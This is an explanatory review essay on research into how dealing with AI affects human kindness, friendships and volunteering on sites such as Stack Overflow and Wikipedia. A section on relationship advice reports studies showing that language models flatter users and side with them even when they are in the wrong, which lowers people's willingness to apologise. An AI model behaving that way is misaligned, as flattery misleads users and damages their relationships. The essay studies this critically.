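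Harrell and Traeger attribute the effect of the bot label partly to empathy. People who expected to play with a bot felt less compassion for it and made less effort to see its point of view. Controlling for empathy moved the ratio in the second experiment from 0.74 to 0.82. But the researchers measured empathy towards the first partner, before the first game, so this does not show that playing with a bot made people less empathetic towards humans. Harrell and Traeger also suggest that people may have found the switch from a bot to a human confusing and so played more cautiously.

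*Reputation-based reciprocity in human-bot and human-human networks* (2025), by the same researchers, reports separate experiments on groups in which people could earn a reputation for helping. Participants were less generous when they knew that some members were bots, apparently because they did not think bots deserved help as humans do. They were also less likely to help someone who had helped a bot than someone who had helped a person. Bots could therefore weaken indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. But this is not evidence of a spillover in the sense used here, because the bots were still part of the group.

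### Less blame and less punishment

People also uphold norms by punishing those who break them, even when they lose something by doing so. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) tested whether unfair treatment by an AI makes people less willing to do this. In four experiments with 2,425 people, participants received an unfair share of money or tasks from either an AI or a human. In a second game, they could give up some of their own reward to punish a different person who had acted unfairly.

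In the first experiment, 12% of people punished the wrongdoer after unfair treatment by an AI, compared with 19% after unfair treatment by a human. In the other three, the shares were 78% and 88%, 74% and 84%, and 64% and 77%. These rates may be higher because the decision in the second game now also affected a player who had been fair. The last experiment, with 1,004 people, is the most convincing because the second game had real consequences and the earlier unfairness concerned time instead of money.

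Zhang and colleagues found that people blamed an AI less than a human for the same unfair decision, and that this made them less eager to punish injustice. Suppose the landlord's software gives Maria the worst cleaning slot every week. She may dismiss it as a fault in the program, then also let it pass when one tenant cheats another. Longoni (2025), one of the researchers behind the experiments, argues in *After interacting with AI, our behavior toward people changes* that people need outrage at unfair treatment to recognise wrongdoing and uphold norms.

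However, "indifference" may be the wrong word. The experiments compared unfair treatment by an AI with unfair treatment by a human, but not with fair treatment or none. Perhaps the AI made people indifferent, or perhaps a human's unfairness made them angry enough to punish the next wrongdoer they met. In the second case, people who had dealt with the AI were behaving as they normally would.

Familiarity with AI does not seem to remove the effect. The researchers ran one of the experiments a year before ChatGPT's release and a nearly identical one a year after, and the gap was about 10 percentage points both times.

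### Machines that seem to have feelings

Kim and McGill (2024) propose in *AI-induced dehumanization* that people think less of each other when machines seem more human. If a robot appears to have feelings, people may group it with humans. But they still think it has less of a mind than a person, so grouping it with humans lowers their idea of what a human is.

In one experiment, 195 people watched a video of the robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour, then read proposals for cutting costs or increasing control at work. Those who had seen it dance were more supportive of replacing workers' meals with shakes, housing them in tiny capsule rooms and tracking their movements (a difference of 0.38 standard deviations). In another experiment, 280 people read that AI was either good or bad at understanding emotions. They then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose a gift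 card that they might win. Of those who had read that AI was good at understanding emotions, 65% chose an Amazon card, compared with 52% of the others.

The effect can also reverse. Kim and McGill showed the two videos to 451 more people and told half of them that the robot could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Among those who weren't told this, people who had watched the robot dance saw others as less human than people who had watched it do parkour, by 0.32 standard deviations. Among those who were told, the dance viewers saw others as more human than the parkour viewers did, by 0.37 standard deviations. Kim and McGill explain that a robot with superhuman senses clearly belongs in a different category, so people compare themselves with it instead of grouping it with humans.

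In a final experiment in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025), 331 people read about a company's virtual assistant. Those who read that it could adapt to customers' emotions were less likely to donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of the company's human agents.

Participants in these experiments watched or read about machines but did not deal with them. The experiments also mostly compared one description of a machine with another, so they show that the description matters. They do not show that people would have been kinder had they never encountered a machine.

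The suggested mechanisms have different implications for design. If people treat others worse because a machine seems human, designers should make it look and sound less human. If the cause is a lack of empathy for bots, as Harrell and Traeger suggest, making the machine more humanlike might help.

### Shops without staff

Machines also remove many of the brief contacts that people have with strangers. Sharon Ng, Xiaoyan Liu and Chi Hoang studied this in nine experiments on shops, hotels and restaurants. *Could AI Be Making Us Less Kind* (2026), from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, summarises the results. People were less willing to donate, volunteer or do favours after visiting or imagining a place run by AI than one with human staff. The table shows seven of the experiments and omits groups that received a treatment meant to remove the effect.

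| What participants did | What the researchers measured | AI or robots | Human staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined a grocery shop | Words in a letter to orphans | 28.7 | 32.5 |
| Imagined a grocery shop | Willingness to buy a charity flower (1 to 9) | 4.75 | 5.77 |
| Imagined shopping alone | Willingness to volunteer (1 to 9) | 7.08 | 7.69 |
| Imagined a grocery shop | Donation out of £10 | £1.88 | £3.05 |
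| Met a hotel receptionist | Choice of a longer, more helpful survey | 44.9% | 60.6% |
| Left a campus shop they had chosen | Volunteer hours offered per month | 1.60 | 2.79 |
| Used a campus shop the researchers assigned | Volunteer hours offered per month | 0.28 | 0.48 |

In the imagined shops, the differences ranged from about 0.1 standard deviations for the letters to 0.45 for volunteering. The evidence from real places is harder to interpret. The receptionist, whether a robot or a man, was the one asking for the favour, and it benefited the hotel, so students may have been more willing to help a person than a robot, which would not be a spillover. The 131 customers who had chosen their own shop also differed in ways the researchers could not fully control for. For example, people in a hurry may prefer a shop without a cashier and have less time to volunteer.

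Only one experiment randomly sent people to a real shop, and its result is weak. The researchers analysed the volunteer hours with Poisson regression, which assumes the variance of a count equals its average. Here the variance was about five times the average, so the method made the result look more certain than it was. In an ordinary comparison of the two averages, the difference of 0.2 hours could easily be due to chance. The same problem affects the letters to orphans, but not the difference between customers who chose their own shop, which is too large to dismiss as chance.

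Ng and her colleagues attribute the effect to a weaker sense of connection with other people. In the flower experiment, people rated this connection at 2.8 out of 7 after imagining the AI-run shop and 4.6 after imagining the staffed one. The difference in connection statistically explained the difference in willingness to buy, but feelings of threat did not.

The gap in willingness to volunteer almost disappeared when people imagined shopping with their family (7.38 after an AI-run shop, 7.42 after a staffed one). But the gap in how connected they felt to society shrank by only about a quarter, from 1.61 points to 1.18. If weak connection were the whole explanation, some of the gap in volunteering should have remained too. Perhaps family reminds people of their obligations whether or not they feel connected to society.

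A short explanation also removed the effect. Some students assigned to the AI-run shop read afterwards that the retailer had introduced the technology to make shopping faster and more convenient. They offered 0.59 hours, slightly more than those who had used the staffed shop, but students varied so much that this result could also be due to chance. The donation experiment gives better evidence. People who read how AI-run shops benefit customers were willing to give £2.69, compared with £1.88 without that information. In another experiment, an appeal that stressed benefits to donors and their families worked equally well after both kinds of shop.

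### Do habits leak from chatbots to people?

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* that effects like these may be early signs of "norm leakage". They propose that people develop habits with AI, such as giving blunt orders and expecting instant compliance, and gradually carry them over to other people. Someone who never has to thank a chatbot or apologise to it may get out of practice at both. Gu and colleagues think flattering AI would make the problem worse because it rewards such habits.

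Gu and colleagues cite the experiments by Tey, Harrell, Zhang, Kim and their colleagues as support for norm leakage, but only some of these involve anything like a habit carried from one setting to another. Harrell and Traeger's participants practised a way of playing over ten rounds, then began a similar game with someone new. Tey and colleagues' participants practised being demanding, but they were no less polite to the AI than to Alex, although politeness is one of the habits that Gu and colleagues expect to weaken. People in Zhang and colleagues' experiments only received an unfair decision, and those in Kim and McGill's watched a video or read a text. The results may therefore reflect several reactions to machines rather than a single process of norm leakage.

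*Can chatbots teach us how to behave* (2025) is more sceptical, and says it is unclear whether people's behaviour towards AI assistants affects how they treat others in real life. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how long the effects last or how large they are outside the laboratory. Most of the experiments measured the effects once, within minutes.

Some effects disappear easily, which also suggests that people had not lost a norm. Shoppers who read a sentence about convenience learn nothing about whether other people help strangers or whether they ought to. If reading it makes them generous again, they probably still held the norm, and the shop had only made it less prominent. This resembles a temporary framing effect more than a lasting change in preferences, a distinction that Bowles and Polania-Reyes draw for payments. The same applies to Kim and McGill's robot, since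 a description of its eyesight is unlikely to rebuild respect for humanity that people had lost.

Still, an effect that a well-chosen message can easily remove may last for years without one, and most people leaving an unstaffed shop will not read such a message.

### How small effects could add up

Small effects could accumulate if each dealing with a machine leaves something behind. Suppose each conversation with an AI makes Maria harsher by 0.24 standard deviations, and a share *w* of any accumulated harshness wears off before the next conversation. Her harshness just after a conversation then settles at

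0.24 / *w*.

If the whole effect wears off between conversations, *w* is 1 and the effect stays at 0.24. If half wears off, it builds up to 0.48. If only a tenth wears off, it builds up to 2.4, which would make a typical regular user harsher than about 99% of people who never use AI. Such a difference would be hard to miss in everyday life, so either most of the effect wears off, each further conversation adds less than the last, or the effect is much smaller outside the laboratory.

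An effect that wore off each time could still matter. An editor who always used a chatbot just before reading submissions would judge them all a little more harshly. Tey and colleagues found no sign that experience with chatbots changed the size of the effect, so the effect might keep recurring in people who use AI every day. They suggest testing a "cool down" period between using an AI and making an important judgement about a person.

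A temporary change in one person could also have a more lasting effect on others. Suppose Maria is less helpful for half an hour after using a chatbot, and Tom asks her for a favour during that time. Her mood passes, but he now expects less of her and may help her less in return. If this happens to many neighbours, the norm may weaken. Researchers could look for this effect in Harrell and Traeger's second experiment, where random pairing matched some people who thought they had met only humans with people who had played with bots. The data are public, so others could check whether the first group became less cooperative over the rounds.

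Researchers could test for lasting change by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot, work with a person or work alone every day for several weeks. They would then observe how participants treated strangers a day, a week and a month after the last session, and ask what participants expected from other people and thought they owed them. Gu and colleagues propose a further comparison, between AI systems that always defer to the user and systems that stay respectful but object to demeaning requests.

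## Does turning to AI for support and advice weaken personal ties?

Turning to AI for support and advice can weaken personal ties, although the effects measured so far are mostly small. People who gave up AI assistants for two weeks saw more people in person and felt slightly less lonely. In other experiments, people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering AI were less willing to make up than people whose AI criticised them. Neither result shows that people had started to care less about each other.

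Unlike the strangers in the spillover experiments, friends and neighbours have a history together and expect a future. Suppose Tom loses his job and Maria spends an evening talking it over with him. A chatbot might have given him better advice, but Maria gives up her time, which shows Tom that he matters to her. He now owes her something, so he has a reason to look in when she is ill. If she says something tactless, they have to sort it out, which gives them both practice in repairing a quarrel.

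How much of this an AI removes depends on how Tom uses it. If he talks to a chatbot instead of Maria, he loses all of it, and he may prefer the chatbot because he will owe it nothing. If the AI writes his apology to Maria, he still has to face her, but he has put little effort into the letter. If he only asks the AI whether he should apologise, he still has to make the effort and deal with the quarrel himself, though the outcome depends a lot on the AI's answer.

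### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty AI services and detected any messages participants sent on ChatGPT from other devices.

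Few of these people used AI as a friend. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Giving up AI still affected their social lives. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group.

| Outcome | Difference | Could easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|
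| Loneliness | −0.10 | No |
| Sense of social support | +0.10 | No |
| Frequency of contact in person | +0.18 | No |
| Daily social interactions | +0.15 | No |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | Borderline |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | Borderline |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | Yes |

The effect on loneliness is small. A randomly chosen person from the 14-day group would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the other group only about 53% of the time. Mood and general well-being did not change detectably.

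When the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 42% described an improvement, 42% little or no change, and 9% a worse or mixed result. About 8% said they had turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues, while 19% had simply looked for more contact and 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions.

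For the people who went back to asking relatives and colleagues, this looks like substitution. But the researchers surveyed only the people who needed help, not the people they turned to. If Tom has not asked Maria for anything in two years, he may be ready to ask again, but she may have lost interest in helping him.

Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered. The group said they were still using AI less, although usage records from those who shared them showed no clear difference. The benefit may have lasted after people returned to their usual AI use, or they may still have been cutting back.

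Participants knew what they had given up, so those who expected life without AI to be more sociable may have reported that it was. The 14-day group also earned a much larger bonus than the one-day group ($80 versus $5.71). About 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, although the results were similar after adjusting for this. Because everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, the study probably missed the people who would find it hardest to do without it.

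### Advice that takes the user's side

Surveys cited in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggest that nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked an AI for relationship advice. Cheng and her colleagues studied *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to agree with, flatter or validate their users too much.

They first gave 11 language models 11,587 prompts of three kinds: everyday requests for advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature. The models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. The 49% appears to mean percentage points, since it matches the average of the results for the three kinds of prompt (48, 51 and 47). If so, the models sided with the user in about 87% of answers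 to everyday requests, compared with 39% for humans.

These rates cover only answers that clearly took a side. A typical model did so for about 29% of the everyday requests and 22% of the harmful statements. The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers chose 2,000 posts where the community had ruled against the writer. About half the time, the models still told these writers they were right. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which newer models have since replaced, so current rates may differ.

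Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of such answers. In the first two, participants imagined they were the person in the wrong in a quarrel from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The table compares people who got flattering replies with those who got critical ones.

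| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Repairing the quarrel meant apologising, taking steps to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Willingness to repair it fell by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points on the seven-point scale. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who got flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got critical ones.

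People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. Each person saw only one kind of reply, so nobody chose directly between flattery and criticism. But if users return more often to a model that flatters them, companies have a commercial reason to keep it flattering.

The harm comes from how the AI answers, not from consulting one. Everyone in the live chat experiment consulted an AI, and the groups differed because of what it told them. When the researchers labelled the same replies as human or AI, the label had no detectable effect on people's willingness to make up. A friend who always took someone's side would presumably do the same harm, but AI is a greater worry because it takes the user's side more often than people do and is available at any hour.

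The comparison also does not show how much of the difference is due to flattery. The experiments had no group that received no advice, and none that received a neutral reply, because people tended to read attempts at neutrality as approval. Flattery may have made people less willing to apologise, or criticism may have made them more willing. If only criticism had an effect, people who received no advice would have been about as unwilling to apologise as those who were flattered.

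Some participants in the live chat may also have been right not to apologise. The Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong in the imagined quarrels, but nobody had judged the real quarrels discussed in the chat. The researchers measured only what people intended to do, so it is unknown how many quarrels went unrepaired.

The results also don't show that the norm of apologising had weakened. Someone can believe that people who hurt their friends should say sorry and still be convinced that the friend was to blame this time. The flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may have kept people's attention on their own side. If this happened after every quarrel, Tom would get little practice in making up, even though he still believed in it. In a longitudinal study cited by Zhao and colleagues, Lujain Ibrahim and others report that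 flattering AI makes dealing with people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time.

### Companionship and loneliness

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the type of voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use.

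However, people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in. Heavy use may harm people, or people who are already struggling may use chatbots more. Random assignment cannot show which is true because the researchers assigned the kind of chatbot, not the amount of use. Every group also had a chatbot, so comparing the groups would not reveal a harm that affected them all equally. If all nine groups had become lonelier, the cause could have been the chatbot or the time of year.

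A smaller experiment, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), did include people without a chatbot. It assigned some people to use a companion chatbot for 21 days and others to play word games. Among the 130 who answered a later survey, 22% of the chatbot group had kept using the chatbot after the 21 days, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing. Companion chatbots therefore do not seem to be habit-forming for everyone who tries them. But people assigned to use a chatbot may be quite unlike those who seek one out.

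In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as time with the chatbot displacing time with people.

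The link is weak, however. When chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive, well-being was only about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced contact. The researchers measured chatbot use and contact in the same survey, so they cannot tell which changed first. A user might have turned to the chatbot because their friends had moved away.

The same problem affects a much larger survey by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that the survey covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. About 68% had asked AI for advice, and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

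A made-up example shows how this link could appear even if AI had no effect on loneliness. Suppose 100 out of 400 young people are lonely, and loneliness makes them more likely to use an AI companion, so that half of the lonely ones use one, compared with a quarter of the others. Then 50 of the 125 users (40%) are lonely, compared with only 18% of the non-users. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) gives some reason to think loneliness does lead to AI use, since most of the children it describes said they used chatbots for homework and when they were stressed, lonely or anxious. Something else, such as a move to a new town, could also cause both loneliness and AI use.

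Gallup's figures show that AI had not entirely replaced friendship for most of the young people who used AI companions. About 93% of all the young people surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without one used an AI companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have such a friendship. AI could still have taken some of the time or confidences they would otherwise have given a friend.

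### Apologies written by AI

AI can also write the messages that keep a friendship going, such as apologies, thanks and condolences. Because these messages are mostly short and conventional, the effort behind them matters more than the wording, as with Maria's handwritten page.

Suppose half of the people who hurt a friend are sorry. A careful apology takes an hour to write, so 80% of the people who are sorry write one, but only 20% of the others do. A friend who receives one can be 80% sure that it is sincere. If AI can write the apology in a minute, everyone who is sorry sends one, and so do 80% of those who aren't. The friend can then be only about 56% sure, barely more than the 50% she would have assumed before the apology arrived.

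In this example, the AI also helps people apologise. One in five of those who were sorry used to say nothing, perhaps because they could not find the words, and now they apologise. Their friends may still want more evidence that they mean it. Tom could mention something only he would know, or go to see Maria in person, and either would be better evidence of his sincerity than a well-written apology.

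Cheng and colleagues' second experiment gives some indirect evidence on how people value the same words from different writers. Participants who thought a person had written the advice rated its quality 0.64 points higher, and the writer's integrity 1.09 points higher, than those who thought an AI had written it. That advice came from a stranger who owed them nothing. The difference might be larger for an apology, because effort is part of what the recipient wants, or smaller if the recipient already trusts the sender.

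To separate the effect of the sender's effort from that of the wording, researchers need to show recipients identical apologies and vary what they say about how the apology was written. They could say the sender wrote it alone, had help with spelling, or let an AI write all of it, and then give recipients a chance to do the sender a favour. If recipients still returned favours after being told an AI wrote the apology, using AI would have reduced the credit the sender got for it but not the reciprocity between them.

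### Carers and people with nobody to ask

A machine can take over parts of elder care that nobody would miss. Suppose Tom spends ten hours a week with his elderly mother, six of them lifting, washing and cleaning and four talking. A robot takes over the chores, and he spends two of the saved hours talking to her. He now spends six hours a week with her instead of ten, but they talk for all six. A study that counted only his hours would record a loss of care, even though his mother might not feel less cared for.

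He could also use the robot as an excuse to visit less often, since it is already with her. If it does the washing-up, they may lose the conversations they had while doing it together, which may have been some of their best. In a care home, the caregiver may not get to decide how to use the time saved. A nurse who no longer has to lift residents might sit and talk with them, or her employer might give her more residents to look after. So the same robot could increase or reduce personal contact, depending on who controls the time it saves.

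Participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment socialised more without AI, which suggests that time saved by AI does not automatically go to other people. But most of them used AI for everyday tasks, and none of the experiments described here involved carers exhausted by physical work. To test this in elder care, researchers could introduce machines at different times in randomly chosen homes and record conversation separately from chores, for both relatives and staff.

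The case for AI support is strongest where no human help would be lost. An evening with a chatbot replaces an evening with Maria only if she was free and Tom would have asked her. Gallup's researchers found that young people with no strong friendships of any kind were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. Without a chatbot, they may not talk to anyone. Zhang and colleagues also cite several studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness or helped people feel heard.

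Chatbots can also be designed to provide support for a limited time. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that helped people rethink their beliefs about a lost relationship, and reports a lasting reduction in distress. About 62% of the chatbot group reported a sudden insight, compared with 19% of a control group that only filled in surveys. The study did not include a group that talked to a friend for the same length of time, so it can't show whether the chatbot did anything a friend could not.

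Advice from an AI can also prompt people to repair their relationships. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, three quarters of the people who got critical replies apologised or admitted fault in their letters. If Tom complains to a chatbot that Maria has been cold to him, and it asks whether he ever thanked her for the evening she gave up, he may well go and see her.

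## Do volunteers give less to shared projects and public life when AI does the work?

Volunteers do give less to some projects, apparently because fewer people ask for their help. The number of questions programmers post on the help site Stack Overflow has dropped by more than 99% from its peak, and AI probably accounts for much of the recent decline. Wikipedia has lost readers to AI, but researchers have not tied the long decline in its number of editors to AI. Many people who maintain free software instead receive more AI-made contributions than they can comfortably check.

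These volunteers mostly help strangers, so they have no friendship to protect. If Maria spends her evenings answering spreadsheet questions on a public forum and stops a year after chatbots arrive, we can't tell why from a count of her answers.

| Why Maria stops | What else researchers should see |
|---|---|
| Nobody needs her answers | Fewer questions, with the easy ones disappearing first |
| Nobody sees or thanks her | Contributions fall where readers leave, even if the need remains |
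| Checking AI-made posts wears her out | People who check others' work cut back most, especially where AI-made posts are common |
| She cares less about helping | She gives less even where need, audience and workload are unchanged |

When a volunteer stops helping, AI has crowded out her motivation only if she cares less about helping. If she stopped because people no longer asked her or thanked her, or because they were flooding the forum, she might start again as soon as that changed.

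### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow was shrinking long before ChatGPT. Its users wrote about 110,000 questions and answers a week in 2016 and 60,000 in 2022. Within six months of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the weekly total had fallen to 40,000.

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) used a difference-in-differences method to separate ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow from the decline already under way. It compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users had less reason or less opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. Two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at then, and two served programmers in Russia and China, where it was not officially available. Suppose posts fell by 30% on Stack Overflow and by 10% on the other sites. Without ChatGPT, Stack Overflow would presumably have kept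 90% of its posts, so keeping only 70% means it had 22% fewer than expected. The paper's actual estimate was 16% fewer on average, rising to about 25% by the end of April 2023.

Answers may have fallen faster than questions. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports that answers fell by 22%, from 543,533 to 425,391, in a simple before-and-after count. This was the largest drop among the kinds of post it examined, and it could mean that volunteers were withdrawing while people still needed them. However, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no change in the votes a typical post received, so volunteers were not getting less appreciation for each post.

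Another possibility is that the remaining questions were harder to answer. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to grade the difficulty of 54,600 Python programming questions. Basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. This is what we would expect if people were turning to chatbots instead, because they would first stop asking the questions a chatbot could easily answer.

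There is weaker evidence for Han and colleagues' further claim that easy questions declined mainly in popular topics, where AI had more text to learn from. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly decline in the share of basic questions grew by 0.13 percentage points in popular topics. The estimate for rare topics was almost as large, at 0.11 points, but was not statistically significant.

Although the share of advanced questions has risen, their number has fallen too. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports a total of 3,862 questions in December 2025, down 78% from a year earlier. If 54% of them were advanced, as with Python, that makes about 2,100. At the old share of 15%, the roughly 17,600 questions asked in December 2024 would have included about 2,600 advanced ones. So programmers now ask each other fewer hard questions too, perhaps because AI can answer them or because they expect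 few experts to be left on the site. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* reports that the monthly total had fallen to 1,442 by July 2026, from 207,204 in March 2014.

### Did people stop helping elsewhere too?

If AI had weakened people's general willingness to help strangers online, other sites should have declined too. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit forums for practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby forums whose posts a chatbot could not easily replace. Posts to the advice forums rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby forums in the six months after ChatGPT's release, and the data ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%.

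To check whether chatbots had written the posts that kept the total steady, Ibrahim and Zaki ran detection software on 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments, including some from as late as 2025. The share of AI-written posts rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice forums than in the hobby forums. In the comments, where people answer each other, the share did not rise any more than in the hobby forums, so as far as such software can detect, people were still helping strangers.

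The Reddit study also raises doubts about earlier estimates. The researchers repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when the true effect had to be zero, and often found "effects" as large as the published ones. Forums for idle curiosity, for example, lost 18% of their posts relative to hobby forums after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been shrinking at that rate. Comparisons between Stack Overflow and other websites can likewise reflect problems that only Stack Overflow had. It banned AI-written content shortly after ChatGPT's release, and *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) cites research that found fewer questions and answers after the ban. This makes the early figure of 16% uncertain. But slow drift is a poor explanation for losing 78% of questions in one year.

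It is still unclear what the people who used to answer questions on Stack Overflow do instead. They may help on Reddit, work on their own software or watch television. Ibrahim and Zaki chose not to track individual accounts because their sample included forums for grieving people and survivors of abuse, and tracking might identify these users.

### Wikipedia's missing readers

Wikipedia's volunteers lose readers when people get the encyclopedia's content from an AI system instead. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026), a former chair of the board of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, describes two ways this could reduce editing. Many editors began as readers who noticed a mistake and corrected it, so fewer readers means fewer new editors. Existing editors also keep editing partly because they can see that people read their work.

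The loss of readers is well documented. In May 2024, Google began showing AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above its search results in the United States. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with the German and French articles on the same subjects, because the summaries were not yet standard in Germany or France. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on readers who saw the summaries was probably larger.

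The Wikimedia Foundation's own figures also show a decline, with human page views about 8% lower in 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Pew Research Center. The Foundation blames AI. In its draft plan for 2026–27, it calls the fall in visits from Google structural and warns that this may affect editors' motivation. It estimates that Wikipedia has 1.5 billion readers a month and 273,000 editors. If all readers were equally likely to edit, losing 8% of them would eventually mean about 22,000 fewer editors. But someone looking up a single date on Google would probably never have become an editor, so the real loss could be much smaller.

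Evidence that AI has reduced editing on Wikipedia is harder to find. Henner reports that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while edits rose by 37%. Much of that period came before ChatGPT, and he calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found no significant change in the number of editors in most of the languages it covered. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost views compared with other articles, but the evidence that they also lost edits was inconclusive.

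*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) covers the longest period, analysing about 18 billion edits to English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025. Edits peaked around 2007, and the number of people who edit articles each month has fallen by about 69%. After ChatGPT's release, edits to policy pages fell by 22% relative to edits to articles, and edits to policy discussions fell by 25%, but the researchers found no change in the long-term trends.

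These results are less reassuring than they sound because Reeves and colleagues used article editing as their baseline. If AI had reduced work on articles and policies equally, their method would not have detected the decline. Policy pages had also been losing edits faster than articles for years, but the model appears to apply the same underlying trend to all parts of Wikipedia, so part of the apparent sudden drops may come from this older difference. Reeves and colleagues did not measure why people edit, and they suggest that future researchers interview editors.

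Reddit forums, by contrast, received more comments from more people after Google introduced its AI summaries, according to research by Zhang and others cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan. The summaries link to Reddit especially often, so they may have brought the forums new readers. AI therefore seems able to increase participation if it leads people to volunteers' work instead of replacing it.

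The Foundation could test how much an audience matters to editors. It plans to show them more about how readers use their articles, possibly including how often sites such as Google and TikTok link to a page. It could give this information to a randomly chosen group of editors first. If they then edited more than the others, some of the earlier decline may have come from editors feeling unread rather than losing the wish to contribute.

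### Free software and the people who check it

Anyone may use, copy and improve open-source software. The maintainers who run a project often earn little or nothing from it directly, but they may gain a reputation, job offers or paying customers when programmers read their documentation, report bugs and ask questions. An AI coding agent can now choose and install the software for a programmer who never learns its name.

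Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, built an economic model of the result. In a simplified version, a developer shares a project if

*d* × *r* × *n* ≥ *τ*,

where *n* is the number of users, *d* the share who deal with the project directly, *r* the reward she gets from each of them, and *τ* the cost of sharing and maintaining it. Suppose *r* is 1 dollar and *τ* is 6,000 dollars. With 10,000 users who all deal with her directly, she earns 10,000 dollars and shares the project. If AI raises the number of users to 15,000 but only 30% still deal with her directly, she earns 4,500 and does not share it, although more people would benefit.

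This model describes developers losing an audience rather than becoming less generous, because they respond only to private rewards. Adding generosity to the model shows how it could protect a project. If the developer also values helping each user at 10 cents, whether or not she hears from them, the 15,000 users are worth another 1,500 dollars to her, which is just enough for her to carry on.

Koren and colleagues point to Tailwind, a toolkit for designing web pages. Its creator reported that visits to its instructions had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80%, even though the toolkit was more popular than ever. One company's troubles cannot confirm the whole model, and Tailwind lost customers rather than volunteers. Koren and colleagues also find that AI increases sharing if only professional developers use it to write code, because it lowers their costs without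 taking away the users who reward them.

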